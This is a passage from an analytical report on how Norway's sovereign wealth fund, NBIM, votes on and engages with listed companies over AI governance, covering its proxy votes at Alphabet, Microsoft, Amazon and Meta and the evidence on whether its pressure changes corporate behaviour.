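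NBIM has supported some climate disclosure despite opposing the energy proposals. At Amazon's 2025 meeting, it opposed the report on data centres but supported a request to disclose all material Scope 3 emissions, the indirect emissions from a company's suppliers and customers. Its reasons for opposing a proposal have sometimes changed. At Microsoft in 2024, it called the risk from AI in oil and gas immaterial, but in 2025 it opposed the same request on the grounds that Microsoft had no significant gap. NBIM may have changed its mind about whether the risk matters, or it may have used different standard wording for the same conclusion.

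### The Alphabet audit committee vote

Shareholders have twice asked Alphabet to add AI to the responsibilities set out in the charter of its board's audit committee. NBIM opposed the request both times, although board accountability is the first thing it asks for in its 2023 AI document.

The 2024 proposal would have made the committee responsible for overseeing Alphabet's AI activities and ensuring that management fully implemented the company's AI Principles. The supporters argued in *AI Principles and Board Oversight* (Investor Alliance for Human Rights, 2024) that the charter already covered data privacy, security and human rights, and that AI was important enough to deserve its own mention. They also found it unclear how the board resolved conflicts between the principles and Alphabet's financial goals.

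In 2026 SHARE, a Canadian organisation that represents investors, filed the proposal jointly with Parnassus Investments and PFA Pension. SHARE (2026) made a more serious charge than supporters had made before, saying that Alphabet's board had "eliminated clear accountability" for overseeing the growing risks of AI.

NBIM's reason for opposing the charter proposal seems to have changed between the two votes. Stewart and Meng print a rationale from NBIM about "overly prescriptive" proposals under the 2024 request on Alphabet's advertising. They list NBIM, Fidelity International, Legal & General and Schroders as opponents of that request, but their voting table shows that all four supported it. All four voted against the charter proposal, so the rationale very probably belongs there. In 2026 NBIM instead said that Alphabet did not appear to have significant gaps.

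There is a good case for calling the votes inconsistent. According to Cyprus Mail, Smith Ihenacho said in 2024 that boards should have a policy on AI and know whether the company is transparent about it. A charter is an obvious place for a board to state who is responsible for AI, and the change would take little effort. Aberdeen supported the 2024 proposal partly because the charter already listed major risks and the company could choose its own wording. Aviva pointed out that the proposal did not create a new structure. Alphabet also develops some of the most capable AI models, and NBIM places particular responsibility on companies that do.

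NBIM's other votes at the 2026 meeting strengthen this case. It voted for the proposals requesting an outside assessment of AI misinformation and a report on customer data privacy. According to Fortune's *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (2026), the privacy proposal was about the risks of governments using Google's cloud and AI technology, and more than 40 investors backed it. So NBIM found Alphabet's disclosure inadequate on two important AI risks, but saw no significant gap in the board's oversight of AI risk in general.

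In NBIM's defence, it holds the whole board accountable in its 2023 AI document and does not ask for a particular committee or charter. A board could reasonably have all its directors oversee AI, especially at a company where AI affects almost every product. If a company has competent oversight but poor public reporting, a report would help investors more than a new line in a charter. Because NBIM uses votes against the companies furthest from its expectations, it can also want Alphabet to improve without supporting every proposal for improvement.

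According to Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), Legal & General asks companies to name a director or committee accountable for AI, which is more specific than anything NBIM asks for. Like NBIM, it still opposed the 2024 charter proposal. It considered Alphabet's existing board structure adequate.

The defence is stronger for 2024 than for 2026. Ensuring "comprehensive and complete implementation" of a set of principles is a lot to ask of a committee of part-time directors, so NBIM could plausibly call that duty prescriptive. In 2026 NBIM relied on its judgement that there was no significant gap, while supporters alleged that the board had removed a safeguard. It did not say what it knew about Alphabet's oversight that would answer this allegation. The vote does not contradict the text of the 2023 AI document, but it leaves other companies with little idea of what oversight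 NBIM would consider inadequate.

At Amazon, NBIM also opposed proposals for a new board committee on AI and human rights in 2024 and for an independent assessment of the board's existing oversight in 2025. It gave the same reason both times, so its objection was not only to new committees. It supported the proposed reports at Netflix and Warner Bros. Discovery, which would have described the board's role in overseeing AI. NBIM seems willing to ask a company to explain its oversight when little is public, but not to tell the board how to organise it.

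### Votes on directors

Investors can also hold a board accountable for AI by voting against its members. NBIM voted for every director at Amazon in 2025 and at Alphabet and Palantir in 2026, including Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and Palantir's chief executive, Alexander Karp.

NBIM opposed Satya Nadella at Microsoft in 2023, 2024 and 2025 because he is both chair and chief executive. It already gave this reason in 2023, at the meeting where it first supported the proposal for a misinformation report. At Meta in 2026, it withheld its vote from John Elkann over the time he could devote to the board, an objection that The Next Web's *Norway's $2.3 trillion wealth fund objects to John Elkann's reappointment* reported. It supported Mark Zuckerberg, who also holds both roles. NBIM's guidelines allow founders to do this for a limited period, which may explain why it voted differently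 on him and Nadella.

None of these votes against directors cited AI, although in 2023 Tangen reportedly warned boards that lacked AI expertise. Some smaller investors' voting policies do provide for opposing directors over AI. According to Majority Action, the pension funds of San Francisco's public employees and of Vermont may do so if poor oversight of AI has materially harmed shareholders. Railpen, which manages British railway pensions, will consider it when there is evidence of "egregious social impact" and inadequate governance. A fund could adopt any of these strict conditions and still rarely vote against a director, but boards would know in advance when their members' seats might be at risk because of AI.

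## Has the fund's pressure changed how companies govern AI?

There is little public evidence that NBIM has changed how any company governs AI. It can try to influence companies through private meetings and its votes. It also publishes its voting intentions before shareholder meetings, which may sway other shareholders, and other investors may adopt its demands. Researchers have measured the effect of publishing these intentions, but not for AI specifically. For private meetings, the closest thing to a measurement is NBIM's study of its own climate work.

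### Private meetings

AI came up in 631 company meetings in 2023, compared with 177 in 2022 and 120 in 2020, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Responsible investment Government Pension Fund Global 2023*. That was about 19 percent of the 3,298 meetings NBIM held that year. The increase is a poor measure of pressure because NBIM counted every meeting where AI was discussed, presumably including those where a portfolio manager asked how a company expected to make money from AI. NBIM also didn't publish its view on AI until August, and generative AI was a common topic that year anyway.

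After sending its view to 60 boards, NBIM chose three priorities for engagement: harm to children in digital environments, AI in health care, and board oversight at companies that develop AI models. It picked health care because it expected AI to affect consumers especially strongly there, Cyprus Mail reported.

Norges Bank Investment Management's *Thematic dialogues in 2024* describes two continuing dialogues on responsible AI, one with 15 technology and consumer companies and the other with 11 companies in pharmaceuticals and health care services. In both, NBIM wanted to convey its view, understand how the companies governed AI, and encourage them to manage the risks to business, people and society.

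NBIM's progress figures are hard to interpret because only some of its objectives involve a change by the company. Its *Responsible investment Government Pension Fund Global 2024* explains that an objective can be to understand a company, convey a view, build a relationship or have an impact on a practice. NBIM can convey a view simply by holding a meeting, even if the company then does nothing. Its progress chart for the 15 companies does not separate these kinds of objective, and NBIM does not name the companies or describe a change that any of them made.

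In August 2024, a year after NBIM published its view, Smith Ihenacho told Reuters that "a lot of competence building needs to be done at board level". She said NBIM spent more time on governance structure with the large technology companies, including whether the board was involved and whether the company had a proper AI policy. She was speaking about companies in general, so her remark is not evidence of how the 60 boards had responded, but it does mean that NBIM did not consider the problem solved.

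NBIM's later statistics do not establish whether its pressure has changed how companies govern AI. The table compares its meetings in 2024 with those reported in its *Responsible investment Government Pension Fund Global 2025*. One meeting can cover several topics.

| Company meetings | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All meetings | 3,313 | 3,198 |
| Meetings on any governance or sustainability topic | 1,986 | 1,498 |
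| Consumer interests | 157 | 97 |
| Data privacy | 25 | 16 |
| Children's rights | 17 | 14 |
| Other social topics | 234 | 150 |
| Other governance topics | 381 | 319 |

Neither year's list of topics has a row for AI, but discussions of it could be counted under consumer interests, data privacy or one of the "other" rows. The numbers in all of those rows fell in 2025, but so did NBIM's total number of governance and sustainability meetings. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether NBIM now raises AI governance more or less often than in 2023.

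The work on children produced a more concrete result, guidance on how companies should report their impact on children's rights in the digital environment. NBIM developed it with UNICEF, the UN children's agency, and they launched it in 2025. UNICEF had reviewed 195 corporate reports and found that only 27 percent of companies meaningfully disclosed this impact. Repeating that review in a few years could test whether reporting has improved, though the guidance covers digital products in general, not only AI.

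### The arithmetic of a vote

The fund owned about 1.35 percent of Microsoft in 2025, when more than 26 percent of votes supported the proposal on human rights due diligence. If every shareholder had voted, the fund could have supplied at most 1.35 of those 26 percentage points, or about a twentieth. Some shareholders do not vote, which raises the fund's potential share of the votes cast. With 80 percent turnout, for example, that share would be about 1.7 percent (1.35 / 0.80). It would be smaller if NBIM had lent out some of its shares, because it cannot vote on shares it has lent.

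NBIM voted against the Microsoft proposal, which received 26 percent support. If the fund had voted in favour, support would have reached about 28 percent. Most US shareholder proposals are non-binding, so even a majority would not have forced Microsoft to act. NBIM argues that a large minority can still prompt a board to respond, but gives no example involving AI.

At Meta and Alphabet, outside shareholders have even less power because of dual-class shares, which give the founders more votes per share. Suppose founders own 15 of a company's 100 shares, with ten votes each, and the other 85 carry one vote each. The founders then have 150 of the 235 votes, or 64 percent. An investor with 1.3 ordinary shares owns 1.3 percent of the company but has about 0.55 percent of the votes.

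According to results collected by Stewart and Meng, the 2024 proposal on AI misinformation at Meta won 54 percent support among independent shareholders but only 17 percent overall. If all the insiders opposed it, independent shareholders cast about 31 percent of the votes (17 divided by 54), so the proposal would have failed even if all of them had supported it. The same calculation for Alphabet's misinformation proposal, which won 46 percent support among independent shareholders and 18 percent overall, gives independent shareholders about 39 percent of the votes.

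NBIM opposes unequal voting rights but has had little recent success influencing European rules on them. In 2024 it objected when the United Kingdom allowed broader use of dual-class shares. It also wanted the EU to require that extra voting rights expire after a set time, but the EU made shares with these rights easier to issue and set no common expiry requirement.

### Do other shareholders follow NBIM's announcements?

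NBIM could influence more votes than its own if other investors follow its published intentions. *Leading by Example* (Fahlenbrach, Rudolf and Wegerich, 2026) tested this with votes from 2019 to 2022. NBIM announces its votes five days before each meeting, but the deadline for electronic voting happens to vary between companies, so other investors can still change their votes after the announcement at some meetings but not at others. The paper compared how the results changed in these two groups of meetings after NBIM began its announcements in 2021, leaving out NBIM's own shares.

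When NBIM announced opposition to a management proposal, other shareholders' votes against the proposal rose by 2.8 percentage points. A negative recommendation from ISS, a firm that sells voting advice to investors, was associated with an increase of about 12 points. When NBIM announced support for a shareholder proposal, other shareholders' support rose by 4.9 points. Its announced opposition to shareholder proposals had no significant effect. If the same pattern holds for AI, NBIM's votes for shareholder proposals have probably mattered more than its votes against them.

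But the 4.9-point estimate is weak evidence about AI. Every AI proposal in NBIM's record above was at a US company, and 98.2 percent of the US shareholder proposals in the study came up at meetings where investors still had time to react, which left almost no US comparison group. Fahlenbrach and colleagues also advise caution, because their test mostly compares the United States and Japan with Italy and Poland. Their data end before the AI proposals began. One of the researchers, Wegerich, is NBIM's head of ESG analytics. Even if the estimate applied to Microsoft, NBIM's support in 2025 would have raised the result only to about 33 percent.

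A second study has far more US data but a weaker design. Mary Ellen Carter of Boston College and three colleagues summarise it in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Impact of Early Release of Voting Positions and Engagement*. They examined more than 174,000 proposals at over 2,200 US companies from 2013 to 2024. After NBIM began announcing its votes early, management proposals it opposed lost significantly more support than those it had opposed before. Other changes around 2021 could explain part of the difference. The effect was stronger when NBIM had met the company before the vote, so meetings and votes may reinforce each other.

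Two votes at Microsoft in December 2024 suggest that NBIM's position does not determine how other investors vote on AI. A proposal for a report on misinformation, which NBIM supported, won 19 percent of the vote, while a proposal for a report on training data, which it opposed, won 36 percent. Aberdeen, Fidelity International, Legal & General and UBS all voted the opposite way from NBIM on both proposals. NBIM's announcements may have moved some votes, but other investors' own judgements mattered more.

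Votes on directors may have more lasting consequences. Fahlenbrach and colleagues found that each additional percentage point of opposition caused by NBIM's announcement raised the probability of a director leaving within two years by 2.1 percent. But Carter and her colleagues found that NBIM had less influence when its vote was predictable, as it is when the fund opposes a director, such as Nadella, for being both chair and chief executive. Other investors would learn something new from a vote against a director over poor oversight of AI.

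### NBIM's example to other investors

Majority Action names NBIM, Legal & General and Railpen as European and British leaders in holding companies to account over AI. Railpen's voting policy has the same three pillars as NBIM's text, and also asks for action in proportion to a company's risk exposure and business model. The similarity could come from NBIM's influence or from shared sources, such as the OECD principles. Majority Action does not report that Railpen used NBIM as a model.

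Other investors pressed companies on AI before NBIM did. A coalition now led by Amundi, Fidelity International, Boston Common and Candriam has engaged large technology companies on ethical AI since 2022. It asks them to publish principles, explain which tools and programmes they use to apply them, and assess AI's effects on human rights.

Several investors go further than NBIM on some points. Legal & General wants boards to receive training on their company's AI risks at least once a year. Railpen says it will consider supporting shareholder proposals on board oversight of AI and AI's effects on the workforce. NBIM has opposed every proposal described above on those two subjects. CalSTRS, the pension fund for California's teachers, met executives from 18 companies in 2025 to ask how AI was affecting workers in sectors such as retail and health care.

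Federated Hermes, an asset manager, concentrates on small and medium-sized companies that build AI into software for businesses and consumers, and finds their managers easier to reach. NBIM's largest holdings matter more to the fund's return, but a shareholder with 1 or 2 percent may get more attention at a smaller company. Fahlenbrach and colleagues also expected NBIM's announcements to have more influence at smaller companies, where other investors have less information.

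The largest US investors have not adopted similar policies. In February 2026 Majority Action found no explicit mention of AI in the voting policies of the 25 largest US asset managers or the 25 largest US public pension funds. Still, among the 15 AI proposals compared above, the US managers MFS, Fidelity and Principal each supported more than 70 percent of those they voted on. Four European managers supported every one they voted on. NBIM's support was below the European average, so it is hard to attribute European managers' greater support to its example.

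### What the climate engagement study measured

NBIM has tried to measure the effect of its meetings on companies' climate targets. It used AI to analyse notes from 32,000 company meetings held over a decade. It then compared 59 companies that it had asked to set net zero targets with companies it had not engaged. One control group matched the 59 by industry, size and emissions. Another was made up of high emitters that just missed NBIM's threshold for engagement.

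Between 2021 and 2025, about ten of the 59 engaged companies (17 percent) set science-based net zero targets. Norges Bank Investment Management writes that the rates were lower among comparable companies and that the difference held across control groups. Its chart shows 17, 7, 16, 2 and 4 percent. If these figures follow the order of the legend, the matched companies were at 7 percent and the high emitters at 16, 4 or 2 percent, depending on when the comparison starts. The gap between 17 and 16 percent would be less than one company, so the result depends heavily on which control group is right.

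Selection is another problem. NBIM considers how likely it is to influence companies when choosing them for its thematic dialogues. If it chose the 59 companies in a similar way, some may already have been preparing a target, and matching by industry, size and emissions would not remove that difference. Other investors, customers and regulators may also have put more pressure on the engaged companies. NBIM acknowledges that many factors influence corporate decisions and concludes only that its engagement "can play a role".

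It is similarly hard to tell how much NBIM's letters about poor sustainability reporting achieved. The fund sent 894 of them over seven years and found greater improvements at the companies it contacted than at others. But it wrote to the weakest companies, which had the most room to improve.

Even a clear effect on climate targets would not show that NBIM's meetings change how companies govern AI. NBIM asks companies for a specific climate target that outsiders can check, and it has applied pressure outside meetings too. In 2023, it voted against directors at 22 companies over climate and filed four climate proposals in the United States. A similar study of AI would need an outcome that is just as easy to observe, such as whether a company publicly states which directors oversee AI. NBIM would have to record this before its first meeting with a company, and also follow similar companies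 that it did not contact. It already scores companies' disclosures, but the four scores in its report for 2025 cover climate, nature, human rights and corruption, not AI.

### Limits on NBIM's leverage

NBIM chose some of the limits itself, such as refusing to micromanage boards, hire lobbyists or join coalitions aimed mainly at policymakers. It still answered 34 public consultations in 2025, on corporate reporting, governance, shareholder rights, climate and nature. It did not list AI among the subjects, although it had called for comprehensive AI rules two years earlier.

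NBIM cannot convincingly threaten to sell its shares in the largest AI companies. It says the 575 companies whose shares it had sold or avoided because of risk would have made up about 60 billion kroner of the fund's reference portfolio at the end of 2024. The fund's Microsoft stake alone was worth nearly six times as much in June 2026. Selling it would move the fund far from its index, and NBIM must keep such deviations within set limits.

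The government has also suspended new ethical exclusions. Until November 2025, Norges Bank's Executive Board could exclude a company on ethical grounds, usually on the advice of the Council on Ethics. Under the temporary guidelines, the board can still reverse earlier exclusions, and the council can still tell Norges Bank where engagement may be appropriate. For now, an AI company linked to serious human rights violations cannot be excluded, though NBIM can still sell its holding for financial reasons. The committee reviewing the rules had until 15 October 2026 to deliver its report, NOU 2026: 11. The temporary guidelines apply until a new framework replaces them.

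In 2026, the US securities regulator proposed rescinding the federal rule that requires companies to put qualifying shareholder proposals on the ballot. Without the rule, shareholders would have to rely on state law and companies' own rules, and boards might find it easier to keep proposals off the ballot. NBIM could still meet with companies and vote on directors, but it would have fewer chances to say publicly where it thinks a particular company's AI disclosure falls short.

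### Too cautious or too political?

Critics who want firmer action can point out that NBIM's votes on board oversight and directors don match its demand for board accountability. NBIM says it is wary of proposals that "impose rigid demands on companies and their boards", and that constructive dialogue works better over time. This is a reasonable position for an investor with about 1 percent of a company. But the public has to trust that the private meetings work, because NBIM has barely described their results on AI.

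Other critics object that a fund owned by a foreign state should not press US companies on social questions. Majority Action describes growing legal and political scrutiny of US investors that do this, and a state-owned fund is even more vulnerable to it. NBIM answers that its only mission is long-term financial return, that it makes no political contributions, and that it raises the topics most relevant to each company's finances. That answer is easier to defend when the company itself is at risk, as with a bank that could face lawsuits over biased lending, than when the harm falls mainly on people outside the company.

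NBIM could partly answer both criticisms by explaining its AI votes in more detail. In 2024 it began to publish fuller reasons for selected votes, and Fahlenbrach and colleagues found that its announcements had more influence when they gave more detailed reasons. Specific explanations would show companies what to fix and let critics judge whether NBIM's concern was financial.
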